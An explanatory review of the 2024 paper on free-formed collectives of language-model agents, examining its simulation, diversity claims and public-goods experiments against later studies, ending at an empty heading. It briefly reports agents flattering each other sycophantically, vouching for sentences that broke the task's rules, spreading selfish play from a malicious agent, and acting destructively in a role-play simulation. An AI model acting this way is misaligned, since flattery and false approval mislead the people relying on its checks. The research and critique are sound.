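# Evolving AI Collectives: the 2024 proposal for open-ended communities of language-model agents

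## What the paper proposes and how its AI community was set up

*Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (2024) is a position paper about groups of artificial intelligence (AI) agents that talk to one another without human direction. Its authors are Shiyang Lai, Junsol Kim and James Evans, from sociology at the University of Chicago, and Yujin Potter, Richard Zhuang and Dawn Song, from electrical engineering and computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. An agent here is a large language model that keeps a history of its interactions and chooses what to say or do next. The authors argue that agents left to interact freely can become more varied in outlook and learn norms that curb harmful behaviour. They call on AI researchers and social scientists to collaborate on studying such groups.

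The paper appeared in July 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Vienna, in a new track for position papers. ICML (2024) counted 75 position papers, alongside more than 2,600 papers in the main track. The track's chair, Wagstaff (2023), asked in *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* for a clear position, support from reasoning and evidence "where appropriate", and a topic likely to start a useful discussion. Reviewers did not have to agree with the position, so acceptance shows that they found the argument worth discussing. It is weaker evidence that the experiments would stand on their own as research findings.

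The authors posted a preprint in February 2024 and revised it in June, and the preprint server still lists it as *Evolving AI Collectives to Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*. In the conference proceedings, the title is *Position: Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*. Without the "to", the title states a result rather than an aim. The preprint's wording fits the experiments better, because the authors call them exploratory and suggestive.

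### Programming by conversation

A language model produces its next words from its context, which is the text it has been given, including its instructions and the conversation so far. Different context leads to different behaviour, even though the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) stay the same. For example, a model that has just read ten formal letters will probably write the eleventh in a formal style.

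Lai and colleagues describe writing to a model as programming because people use text to set, update and improve its behaviour, as they use code in ordinary software. A message from another model can also change its behaviour, and they call this kind of influence between agents cross-programming. The effect lasts only while the text stays in the context, so an agent that loses its old conversations also loses the changes they made.

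*Evolving AI Collectives* defines a free-formed AI collective as a group of agents that interact without pre-assigned relationships, roles, contexts or objectives. The agents choose their own partners, topics and actions. Most multi-agent systems work differently. ChatDev, for example, writes programs through a pipeline in which each agent has a fixed software engineering role (Dochkina, 2026, *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) places the two kinds of system on a spectrum, because agents in a simulation with scripted roles also volunteered help, gave in to criticism from their peers and sometimes acted destructively, though nobody had designed them to.

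Lai and colleagues claim four benefits for free-formed collectives. People would have less designing and training to do, since the agents would shape one another. The agents would develop "subjectivities", meaning perspectives, opinions and values of their own that grow out of their particular conversations. Together they would offer a wider range of ideas than humans do. They would also form self-reinforcing norms that make the group more resistant to bad behaviour. The authors tested the last two claims mainly with a sentence-writing exercise and a money game, both run after the simulation described in this section.

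The authors argue for less design work because of scale. They grant that aligning a few agents with human needs can be straightforward, but hold that the complexity and cost of coordination rise exponentially as the group grows to hundreds, thousands or millions. They would rather have people design the environment and let the agents work out their own relations. Arithmetic supports part of this argument. Ten agents form 45 possible pairs, a thousand form 499,500 and a million form about 500 billion, and no designer could specify that many relationships one at a time. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, which is far slower than exponential growth. Designers also rarely need to treat each pair separately, just as a large company doesn't need a separate rule for every two employees.

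The paper's experiment used ten agents, so it did not test the claim about scale. Dochkina came closer, testing groups of 4 to 256 agents on set tasks such as planning a security overhaul, with another language model grading the results. In the best arrangement, agents worked in a fixed order, saw the finished work of those before them and picked their own roles. With 16 agents, this scored 14% higher than having one agent assign the roles. With eight agents, it scored 44% higher than letting all of them decide at the same time, a fully autonomous arrangement that also did worse than central control. On the simplest tasks, quality held steady between 64 and 256 self-organizing agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 3.5% better when it chose its own role than when it had a fixed one, but GLM-5 did 9.6% worse. These agents had assigned tasks, so they were not a fully free-formed collective, but the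 results suggest that designers can let agents choose their roles as long as they keep some of the structure.

### The cocktail party simulation

To watch a free-formed collective develop, Lai and colleagues ran what they call a cocktail party. They set up ten agents, L1 to L10, all running on Claude 2.1, a model from the company Anthropic that was among the most capable at the time. The agents had the same weights and, apart from their names, the same instructions. None had a personality, a job or a goal. The party lasted 30 rounds, and in each round messages from a "mediator" took the agents through three steps:

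1. Each agent could invite one other agent to chat.
2. Each agent read the invitations it had received and accepted as many as it liked.
3. Agents who had agreed to talk did so one-on-one, on any topic, until one of them left.

In the paper's sample conversation, L3 and L5 greet each other as old friends, trade compliments at length and agree that parts of human experience should stay unexplained.

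Identical agents can come to behave differently in this set-up because their words are chosen partly randomly. The experiment used a temperature of 1, which leaves a good deal of randomness in the output, so two agents with the same instructions could invite different partners in round 1. Each agent's history was part of its context when it next picked a partner, so an early difference could affect many later choices.

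The authors measured how varied the agents' partners were with two ratios, each calculated over a moving window of ten rounds and averaged across agents. The Distinct Agent Conversation Ratio is the number of different partners an agent talked to, divided by the number of conversations it had. An agent that had ten conversations with five partners would score 0.5, and one that had all ten with the same partner would score 0.1. The Distinct Agent Invitation Ratio is the number of different agents an agent invited, divided by the number of invitations it sent.

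Both ratios fell, by 0.006 per round for conversations (p < 0.001) and 0.010 for invitations (p = 0.002), where p is the probability of a trend at least this strong if there were no real one. Between the first full window and the end of the party, these slopes amount to drops of about 0.12 and 0.20, or roughly one fewer partner for every ten conversations and two fewer for every ten invitations. The invitation ratio is the cleaner measure. An agent could accept any number of invitations but had only nine possible partners, so its conversation ratio could fall simply because it was talking more.

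The authors also drew separate networks of who talked to whom in the first 15 rounds and the last 15. They saw several local clusters with no single centre, a pattern they compare to human social networks. In a plain-language summary, *LLM Collective Behaviors*, Zhuang describes "tight-knit social circles" and agents returning to the same "friends".

The authors suggest that the agents may be mirroring homophily, the human tendency to seek out people like oneself. This is hard to reconcile with the set-up, since all ten agents began alike and none was more similar to L1 than any other. Familiarity is a simpler explanation. L1 and L10 talked often, and once L1's context was full of friendly exchanges with L10, L1 was likely to name L10 again. Separating the two explanations would require agents that start out different, so that an agent could be most similar to one peer but most familiar with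 another.

After Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, the authors repeated the party with the new model. Its agents talked at greater length and filled the context window, the most text the model can take in at once, within ten rounds. To reach 30 rounds, the authors removed the oldest conversations as new ones came in. The resulting network was more evenly connected. Almost every agent had talked to every other at least once, and the authors name only one tight-knit group, agents 6 and 9. Both ratios were higher on average than with Claude 2.1, though they still declined over the rounds.

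The authors describe the Claude 3 results as consistent with the earlier ones. That is fair for the downward trend and generous for the clusters. They think that Claude 3 agents can manage a larger circle of contacts and that clusters might need more rounds to appear. Forgetting could also have played a part, since an agent that has lost its early conversations has less to draw it back to those partners. The model and the memory changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. (Anyone checking the plots should know that the authors, when discussing Claude 2.1, refer by mistake to the Claude 3 figures.)

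### What the design can show

The party shows that copies of one model can drift toward repeat partners without being told to, as happened with two versions of Claude. It is much less clear how often this would happen, because the authors never state how many parties they ran. They present one early and one late network for each Claude model, and each dot in their trend plots is a single agent, so the results appear to rest on one party per model. They also ran the party with Google's Gemini Pro, but report only that some of its sentences mixed languages. They do report 20 repetitions of the money game.

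Because there was only one party, a small p-value describes a trend within that party and can't be used to predict what another would look like. The ten agents kept influencing one another, so they are not independent observations. Neither are the ten-round windows, since each shares nine rounds with the next. The authors acknowledge that network structures may vary by chance. The sentence-writing exercise and the money game used agents from the same party, so any peculiarity of that party carried over into both.

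Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. They ran each version of their simulations 30 times and treated the whole run, rather than the agent, as the unit of analysis. In one test, two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if both cooperate. When the researchers reformatted the description of the players' strategic character without changing its meaning, cooperation fell from 98.2% to 23.0%. The same change shifted cooperation by an average of only 27 percentage points against opponents with fixed strategies, so interaction magnified the effect of wording for this model. Interaction reduced the effect for a DeepSeek model. The cocktail party could be more or less stable than this, but we can't tell which from one wording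 of the prompt.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), the same researchers ask relatively little of exploratory work, but they still want evidence that a result does not depend on a single prompt, model or seed (the starting point for a simulation's random choices). Lai and colleagues partly met the condition on models, but they did not show that the party would turn out the same way with another prompt or seed.

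Their prompt also limited the collective's freedom. It described the exercise as a "game consisting of 30 rounds" and set out the rules for every step. Agents could pick their partners and topics, and they could decline to chat. They could not talk in threes or address the whole group, and they knew from the start when the party would end. They therefore had much less than the "full autonomy" over actions in the authors' definition. Since every conversation had exactly two participants, the rules themselves encouraged the agents to form pairs.

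Whether the word "game" changed the agents' behaviour is unknown. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026), an audit of language-model simulations, gives some reason to worry about such cues. Across 576 studies, six leading models worked out the purpose of the experiment from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. Open-ended societies of agents did better. Of those the auditors could score, 87.5% passed the test of whether the purpose was hidden from the agents, so the Claude agents are less likely to have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The auditors also exempt studies concerned only with how a group of machines behaves. That exemption covers most of Lai and colleagues' claims, but not their comparisons with human friendship.

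One problem from the audit still applies to the party. When agents know each other only by name, a model's bias toward certain names can influence whom it picks. At the start of the party, the agents knew only each other's labels, which the prompt gave as "L1, L2, L3, etc." Running the party again with shuffled labels would show whether the same numbers always end up popular.

### Embeddings

The ratios and networks record who talked to whom. To compare what the agents said, "Evolving AI Collectives" uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A separate model trained for the purpose, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, turns each text into 3,072 numbers. These work like coordinates on a map, but with thousands of dimensions instead of two, and texts with similar meanings are close together. For example, "The dog chased the ball" is close to "A puppy ran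 after its toy" and far from "Interest rates rose in March".

The distance between two lists measures how much two texts differ in meaning. For the party, the authors collected each pair's conversations over ten rounds, converted them into embeddings and measured how far they were from the average of all conversations in the same period. A larger distance means that a pair's talk was more unusual for the group. It doesn't show why, because a new subject, a change of tone, a switch of language or nonsense can all change a text's embedding.

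## Does free interaction make language models more diverse?

Lai and colleagues claim that the agents grew more varied. Their evidence is the embeddings of the party conversations and a writing exercise that the agents did afterwards.

### What the pairs talked about

The authors called two agents a "tight" pair if they had more than five conversations during the party, and a "loose" pair otherwise. The distance between a pair's conversations and the group's average grew by 0.002 per round for tight pairs (p = 0.017) and shrank by 0.001 for loose pairs (p = 0.004). The authors take this to mean that close partners develop interests of their own, while conversations between occasional partners become more alike.

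Over the whole party, the slopes amount to a rise of about 0.04 and a fall of about 0.02. The paper gives no example of two conversations that far apart, so it is hard to know whether a reader would notice the difference. It also doesn't report whether the group's conversations spread out overall, which could have gone either way because some pairs moved outward and others inward.

With Claude 3, tight and loose pairs both moved away from the average, by 0.002 and 0.001 per round respectively (p < 0.001 for each). The authors call this consistent with the first party because tight pairs moved away in both. But the loose pairs changed direction, so only the Claude 2.1 results support the idea that occasional partners grow alike.

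The authors also point to a sentence from the party they ran with Gemini Pro, in which an agent called the future of language models "both exciting and 充滿希望" (Chinese for "full of hope"). They describe such sentences as pidgin or creole dialects and propose that agents may go beyond human conventions of language. But a Chinese phrase in an English sentence is much less than a pidgin, which is a simplified language that people develop when they have no common one. Bilingual people often switch languages mid-sentence. The authors mention training on several languages as a possible cause, and they don't show that other agents began mixing languages too.

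### The seven-word sentences

In the writing exercise, agents had to write sentences of up to 40 words that each used seven given words. One set was "moonlight", "murmured", "timeless", "ocean", "enigma", "concealed" and "journey". The authors used five such sets and compared three conditions:

- **Individual:** A single agent answered alone, over and over, until it had given as many answers as the group.
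- **Collective:** The party agents chose partners, brainstormed with them one-on-one and then wrote their own sentences.
- **Bridged:** The experimenters paired each agent with the one it had talked to least at the party.

The authors measured variety by the variance of the sentences' embeddings, which is larger when the sentences differ more in meaning. A valid sentence had to be coherent, use all seven words, stay within the limit and not repeat another answer.

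| Condition | Embedding variance | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.078 | 82.3% |
| Collective | 0.091 | 94.7% |
| Bridged | 0.110 | 93.2% |

Bridged pairs were clearly more varied than the single agent (p = 0.001). Self-chosen pairs were also more varied, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.254). "Evolving AI Collectives" nevertheless presents it as reinforcing its claim about free-formed collectives. With Claude 2.1, variety rose reliably only when people overrode the agents' choice of partner. Both kinds of pair gave more valid answers than the single agent (p < 0.001).

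The pattern for variety was reversed with Claude 3. Self-chosen pairs were significantly more varied than a single agent, and bridging added nothing. The paper suggests that there were no distant agents left to bridge, since almost all of them had already talked to each other. That explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result was known. With both models, some arrangement of pairs did better than one agent working alone.

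The exercise can't show that the party caused this. The paired agents had been to the party, but they had also brainstormed before answering, and there were ten of them with ten different histories. New agents that brainstormed in pairs without any party history would have helped separate these explanations, but the exercise included none. The bridged agents also got unequal help, because L1 was in four of the eight bridged pairs.

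"Evolving AI Collectives" attributes the higher share of valid answers partly to partners checking each other's work, but its sample brainstorm shows little checking. L2 offered a sentence in which only one of the seven required words, "journey", appeared in the required form. L1 called it "especially evocative", and L2 then said that the set used all the key words. Two of the five final answers in the paper also replace required words with variants such as "murmuring" and "enigmatic".

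The exercise had no human baseline either. The authors claim "functional diversity beyond the limits of human variety", but they compared Claude only with itself, not with people writing sentences from the same words.

### Where conversations between models end up

The sample conversation between L3 and L5 gives some reason to doubt that the agents were exploring widely. They never disagree in its twelve messages. L3 opens by asking about technology and human values. L5 replies with praise and a mention of "sacred questioning", L3 admires L5's "poetic grace", and each reply repeats the other's phrases in grander form. By the end, both are bowing and L5 writes "Onward with grace for the eternal mystery". L3 does suggest regular forums on AI ethics, and L5 agrees, but neither works out what the forums would do.

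Anthropic described a similar drift in 2025 in a later model, Claude Opus 4. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90% of conversations between two copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations keep falling into. Models from other companies drifted the same way in *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026), where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached the spiritual or symbolic stage within the first half of a dialogue and stayed there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge that assigned the stages.

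Ko and Geiping found less exotic end states when they had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Conversations started in the same region of embedding space, then moved toward an ending typical of the model, whatever the topic. This also happened when the researchers replaced the opposing roles with neutral ones. When different models debated, some influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku drew its partners toward its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily swayed.

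If copies of one model tend toward the same ending, this works against variety in a group of ten copies. The L3–L5 chat is consistent with that, but it is only one conversation, and Lai and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

### Semantic collapse

Lai and Evans, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, later helped run a much longer test. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) found that interacting models explore a narrowing range of meanings even as their vocabulary grows.

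Their basic set-up had three copies of a model and no topic, task or roles. The instructions placed each agent in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules". In every round the agents spoke in random order, and by default each message went to the other two, who responded. Agents could draw on recent rounds and on older exchanges retrieved from memory. The researchers ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each for 1,000 rounds. They used four main measures:

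- **Vocabulary:** The number of different words used so far.
- **Within-run diversity:** The distance between the latest ten rounds and the first ten, calculated as 1 − cos(e<sub>t</sub>, e<sub>1</sub>), where e<sub>t</sub> is the embedding of the latest rounds and e<sub>1</sub> that of the first. Texts with identical embeddings score 0.
- **Cross-run diversity:** The same kind of distance between separate runs of one model at the same point.
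- **Vendi Score:** An estimate of how many distinct meanings a sample contains, divided by the sample's size. Ten identical passages would score 0.1 and ten completely unrelated ones would score 1.

Vocabulary grew throughout, but the conversations soon stopped moving further from their openings. Their average distance from the opening was 0.192 over the last 500 rounds. Separate runs also stayed fairly close to each other.

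A constant distance from the start does not prove narrowing, because a conversation could keep finding new subjects that are equally far from its opening. The other two measures are more direct, and both fell. The Vendi Score dropped slightly, from 0.716 in the first third of the messages to 0.696 in the last third. In a separate analysis based on word counts, the effective number of topics in a ten-round stretch dropped more, from 2.4 in the first 100 rounds to 1.6 in the last 100. "Collapse" is a strong word for these changes.

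The comparison with people shows a wider gap. The researchers took six questions from Reddit's r/AskReddit forum, gave them to groups of three agents and compared equal amounts of text. Within-run diversity averaged 0.507 for the Reddit threads and 0.367 for the models, a difference of 0.140 (95% confidence interval 0.109 to 0.160). The threads had many more contributors, but adjusting for that only reduced the difference to 0.126. This comparison provides the human baseline that the 2024 paper lacked, though for discussion rather than sentence-writing.

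Kong and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of intervention:

- **Settings and instructions:** They changed the temperature, the length of replies, the prompt, the memory, the way agents retrieved memories and the method of choosing words.
- **The models:** They mixed models from different companies, used versions with weaker safety training, suppressed sycophancy (excessive agreement) and trained a model to produce varied output.
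- **The group:** They changed the number of agents, switched to other software for running them and injected random noise.

None of the interventions reliably restored coherent variety. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary about 36-fold, but its within-run diversity fell from 0.15 to 0.02 as the text turned to gibberish. Training for variety made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense.

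The researchers suggest that a feedback loop causes the narrowing. Everything a model writes becomes context for what comes next, so common words and ideas become more likely to return and rare ones drop out. When they replayed transcripts through Llama-3-8B, they found parts of the network that look up an earlier passage and promote whatever followed it. The repeated continuation was the model's top prediction in 61.1% of 759 such cases. This evidence comes from one small model, and the researchers call the loop a candidate explanation. The loop is consistent with their finding that a single model talking to itself also levelled off. Sycophancy is a weaker explanation, since cutting it by 58% did not stop the narrowing.

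### Can both results be right?

Kong and colleagues cite the 2024 paper as evidence that groups of models can outperform single ones, but they did not rerun the party. The two set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Lai and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 10 | Usually 3, with tests of 1, 5 and 10 |
| Partners | Chosen by the agents, one-on-one | Everyone, by default |
| Length | 30 rounds of full conversations | Usually 200 or 1,000 rounds of short messages |
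| Distance measured from | The group's average at the time | The start of the conversation, and other runs |

The difference in measures alone could explain much of the conflict between the 2024 and 2026 results. Two pairs of agents can move apart from each other while each pair talks about fewer and fewer things. The 2024 measure would then show growing diversity, while the 2026 measures would show narrowing.

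Duration could also matter. In the longer study, conversations moved away from their starting point at first and slowed down later, so a short party might show only the early movement. But rounds in the two studies are not equivalent, because one round of the party could contain several long conversations.

Group size is a less likely explanation. The 2026 researchers ran groups of ten for 30 rounds, as in the party, and found a larger vocabulary but no consistent gain in semantic diversity. They did only two such runs for each of three models.

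That leaves partner choice, which they did not test. Separate clusters of agents might preserve differences that would disappear if every agent heard everything. But separate runs of the same model stayed fairly similar even with no contact. The obvious test would be a party with hundreds of rounds, scored with both sets of measures.

### Different models and looser groups

Lai and colleagues gave identical models different conversations, but variety can also come from starting with different models. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, tested all 276 possible pairs of 23 models, including each model paired with itself. Potter, Lai, Evans and Song worked on both this paper and the 2024 proposal. The researchers measured how similarly the two models in each pair represent the same texts internally, then had the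 pair play four cooperation games and do four creative tasks.

Pairs of more similar models cooperated better. In a game where one model guessed the other's secret word from a hint, the most similar pairs guessed correctly about 66% more often than the least similar. In the creative tasks, such as writing a haiku about a whale and a walnut tree, similar pairs produced fewer distinct answers. The quality of the answers showed no clear trend with similarity. These results suggest that the party's ten copies of Claude were well suited to cooperating but not to producing new ideas.

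Mixing models did not stop the loss of variety in the longer conversations that Kong and colleagues studied. This is compatible with Potter and colleagues' findings, because Potter and colleagues looked at what a pair wrote after one brainstorm, while Kong and colleagues tested whether variety lasted for 200 rounds.

A group's structure also affects how diverse its ideas are. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 10,000 research proposals that groups of agents wrote on 20 topics. It measured diversity with the Vendi Score, not divided by sample size, which estimates the number of distinct ideas. Groups playing early-career researchers with no leader scored 8.08, compared with 4.65 for groups playing experts from different fields. DeepSeek-V3 rated the experts' proposals slightly higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88,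 but the same model had also played the researchers.

Increasing the group size from three to seven agents raised the score only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Having agents write down ideas alone before any discussion produced the most variety at the start, and splitting them into subgroups made disagreement last longer. The subgroup result is the best support for the 2024 paper's ideas about local clusters, although the experimenters designed these subgroups.

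Chen and colleagues attribute the loss of variety mainly to how agents interact, but the collapse study found that variety levelled off even without interaction. Interaction and the models themselves can both contribute. In Chen and colleagues' own proposal experiments, GPT-5.1 stayed within a narrow range of ideas under every group structure they tried, which suggests that good group design can protect a model's existing variety but adds little to it.

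### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, provides evidence from a far larger group. Agents post, comment, vote and join topic-based communities called submolts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 185,000 active agents by early October. The number of active agents peaked near 124,000 a week around the launch and later fell to less than a tenth of that.

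How much of this is free interaction between agents is disputed. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, and that Moltbook had no way to check whether an agent was acting on its own. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Moltbook therefore falls short of the 2024 definition of a free-formed collective, which rules out pre-assigned roles and goals. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) proposes a way to detect direct human prompting from the timing of posts. Agents left alone tend to post on a regular schedule, which is disrupted when a person tells an agent to post right away. But a regular schedule doesn't rule out human influence through the files.

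*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied the site's first weeks. The average content of posts soon changed little from day to day, but individual posts stayed very different from one another and showed no sign of clustering over time. This appears to support the idea that free agents stay diverse.

Agents on Moltbook barely influenced each other. Li and colleagues compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no closer than the earlier ones to the post it had commented on, and the result was much the same when they used randomly chosen posts instead. Agents did not move toward the style of their own most upvoted posts either. The researchers conclude that an agent's output depends on its model or initial prompt. If so, the variety on Moltbook came from those models and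 prompts rather than from cross-programming.

The added diversity also fades over time. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026), whose researchers included Kim and Evans from the 2024 paper, followed 30,076 regularly active agents in data covering nearly five months. Individual agents' output became less varied, and agents became slightly more similar to one another. The longer period probably explains why this study found a decline that the earlier one did not.

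A minority of agents stayed novel, and the researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out why. Owners of the more varied agents tended to supply wide-ranging material and to change it when the output became repetitive. Agents that stood out from their peers often had material drawn from their owners' particular experiences and interests. Intervening more often did not by itself distinguish these owners from those with less novel agents, who also noticed the repetition but cared less about avoiding it. The study can't prove that the owners' habits caused the novelty, since the researchers picked agents that were already novel.

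## Do AI groups learn to cooperate and resist selfish agents?

To test their claim about protective norms, Lai and colleagues had agents play a game for imaginary money. Some agents had been through the cocktail party simulation, and others had no history.

### The Public Goods Game

In a Public Goods Game, players pay into a shared pot, the experimenter multiplies it, and everyone gets an equal share. The group gains when players give, but each player gains by withholding. In this version, two agents started with $100 each and chose how much to contribute. The pot grew by a factor of 1.3 before the players split it, so each dollar contributed paid 65 cents to each of them. If a player contributes c<sub>i</sub> and its partner contributes c<sub>j</sub>, the player ends with:

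100 − c<sub>i</sub> + 0.65(c<sub>i</sub> + c<sub>j</sub>)

The extreme cases work out as follows:

| | Partner gives $100 | Partner gives $0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player gives $100** | Player ends with $130 | Player ends with $65 |
| **Player gives $0** | Player ends with $165 | Player ends with $100 |

Each dollar a player contributes costs it 35 cents, so it ends up $35 richer by giving nothing than by giving all $100, whatever its partner does. In a single game, a player that cares only about its own money should therefore give nothing. If both players do this, each ends with $100 instead of the $130 they would each have if both gave everything. "Evolving AI Collectives" states that both agents must contribute everything to maximize their benefits, which is true of their combined total but not of either player's own payoff.

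In repeated games, giving can benefit the giver, since players can reward generous partners and punish selfish ones. The prompt described a single game, although some agents went on to play another. It also never stated outright that players keep the money they hold back; the wording was "keep whatever amount you receive". An agent that took this literally would see no reason to withhold money. But all the agents had the same rules, so a misreading can't easily explain why some groups gave more than others.

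### Agents from the party gave more

With Claude 2.1, agents without party history gave $72.50 on average. Both pairs with party history gave significantly more. L1 and L10, who had often talked at the party, gave $87.80 (p = 0.001), and L1 and L6, who had never talked, gave $97 (p < 0.001).

The authors suggest that interaction built trust and a commitment to the group's welfare. In one game log, an agent cites its "rich dialogues" with L1 as a reason to match L1's contribution. Personal trust could explain why frequent partners were generous, but not why two agents who had never met gave even more (p = 0.009). A community-wide norm could explain why strangers were generous, but not why they gave more than familiar partners. The authors suggest that the agents had different personalities, which is hard to check with only two pairs, both including L1.

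The basic result held for Claude 3. Agents without history gave $69.25, while L1 and L6 from the new party gave $86.88 (p < 0.001).

### How selfishness spread

The authors then introduced a malicious agent that contributed nothing, and followed its influence along a chain of games:

1. A normal agent plays the malicious agent. It now has what the paper calls a first-order infection.
2. That agent plays a second normal agent, and the authors compare its contribution with what it gave before the infection. The second agent now has a second-order infection, because it has played someone who met the malicious agent.
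3. The second agent plays a third, and the authors compare its contributions in the same way.

The researchers ran the chain 20 times without party history and in two groups from the Claude 2.1 party. In group A, the chain went from the malicious agent to L1, L10 and then L9. In group B, it went from the malicious agent to L1, L6 and then L8. They later repeated the experiment with Claude 3.

| Agents | Giving before and after first-order infection | Giving before and after second-order infection |
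|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, no party history | $72.50 → $34.00 | $80.00 → $27.00 |
| Claude 2.1, group A | $100.00 → $79.75 | No effect |
| Claude 2.1, group B | $100.00 → $86.75 | No effect |
| Claude 3, no party history | $65.75 → $39.75 | $82.85 → $55.50 |
| Claude 3, with party history | $66.25 → $41.00 | $75.00 → $64.50 |

For Claude 2.1, meeting the malicious agent reduced later giving by $38.50 among agents without party history, compared with $20.25 in group A and $13.25 in group B. The reductions in both groups were significantly smaller (p = 0.002 and p < 0.001). But L1 was the agent that met the malicious agent in both groups, so the first-order results depend on one agent's history.

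The missing second-order effect is less impressive than it looks, because the second agents in groups A and B had much less selfishness to resist. In group A, L10's partner gave $79.75 on average, so L10 profited however much it gave. Without party history, the second agent faced a partner giving only $34. An agent that gave that partner $80 would end with about $94, less than it started with.

With Claude 3, by contrast, the party gave almost no protection to the agent that met the malicious player. This first-order infection cut giving by $26.00 without party history and by $25.25 with it. The benefit appeared only in second-order infection, where giving fell by $27.35 without history and $10.50 with it. This second-order comparison is fairer than the one for Claude 2.1, because the infected partners gave about the same in both conditions ($39.75 and $41.00). Still, the authors report no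 significance test for it, and one might expect a norm against selfishness to help the agent that faces selfishness directly, which the party history barely did.

The starting figures for Claude 3 are also puzzling. The agent with party history gave $66.25 before infection, almost the same as the agent without it, even though L1 and L6 had given an average of $86.88. These figures can't come from the same games, because if one of the two had given $66.25, the other would have had to give $107.51, more than it had. Either the infection games involved another agent, or giving varied considerably between sets of games.

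"Evolving AI Collectives" also reports runs of the chain with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro, in which infection significantly reduced giving at both steps. Those agents had no party history, so the runs show that selfishness can spread among other models, but not that a community protects them.

### A group norm or friendly context?

A simpler explanation for the generosity is that the party filled the agents' contexts with long, friendly conversations. The paper's analysis found the talk almost exclusively positive, "even sycophantic". A model that has just read thousands of words about shared values and mutual admiration may continue in that spirit with any partner. This would account for the generosity between L1 and L6, who had never met. It could also explain why one bad game did less damage after the party, since the game was a small part of a long history, while agents that had not been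 to a party had no other history.

In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) showed that context can make agents give more even when they have no earlier community. Four copies of Llama 3.1 70B read a short story and then played five rounds of a Public Goods Game. Stories about teamwork led to significantly higher contributions than nonsense stories or an instruction to maximize one's own reward. However, the prompt told agents that the story influenced their behaviour, which is a stronger push than friendly chat. When one player always gave nothing, the others gave less, whichever story they had read.

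The 2024 experiment needed a comparison group of agents that had equally long and friendly conversations with outsiders, to separate the effect of a group norm from that of friendly context. If these agents gave as much to L1 as L6 did, belonging to L1's community would not be necessary for that level of giving. Another group could have read the same amount of neutral text to test whether length alone matters.

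*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar control. It studied games of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of 28 combinations of model and game, longer histories reduced cooperation. In a Public Goods Game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated 75.4% of the time when it could see two rounds and 4.0% when it could see 80, while Llama 3.3 70B stayed at or near 100%. In a different game, the researchers kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented records of cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested, which indicates that the content of the history mattered.

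The experiment included 20 repetitions of the games but only one party, so it can't show whether communities tend to develop protective norms. The party's composition may also have encouraged giving, since Potter and colleagues found that similar models cooperate better.

### What would count as a norm?

High contributions alone don't show that a group has a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026) uses a definition from social science that also requires members to have beliefs about what others typically do and what people ought to do. Agents that contribute because they copy their partners, or because the prompt makes them agreeable, may lack beliefs about what people ought to do.

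The researchers tested this by having 12 agents play 20 rounds in groups of four. After each round, every agent privately reported what contribution it thought was typical and what it thought was acceptable. The researchers used four fairly small models and ran each condition ten times. Agents came to agree more on both questions, though less on what was acceptable than on what was typical. An agent that had given one token less than it called acceptable raised its next contribution by about 0.2 tokens on average, but GPT-4o-mini agents barely adjusted.

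The team then replaced four of the 12 agents with new ones whose idea of an acceptable contribution was half the group's. The gap between the newcomers and the rest nearly closed within five rounds when the replacement came after 20 rounds, but some of it remained when the replacement came after ten. This is better support for self-regulation than the 2024 games, because the experiment tracks expectations as well as money and suggests that established norms are harder to disrupt. But the prompt invited agents to consider "what seems to be expected in the group", and just asking agents for their expectations raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens out of ten, so the experimenters supplied part of the mechanism. The newcomers were also less generous than the group, not completely selfish.

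Agents may have trouble learning norms by watching others. In *NormGym* (2026), a test of how agents learn a community's unfamiliar rules, models learned from their own violations but not from seeing others follow or break the rules. If every member had to break a norm to learn it, the norm would spread slowly through a large group.

### How many selfish agents can a group absorb?

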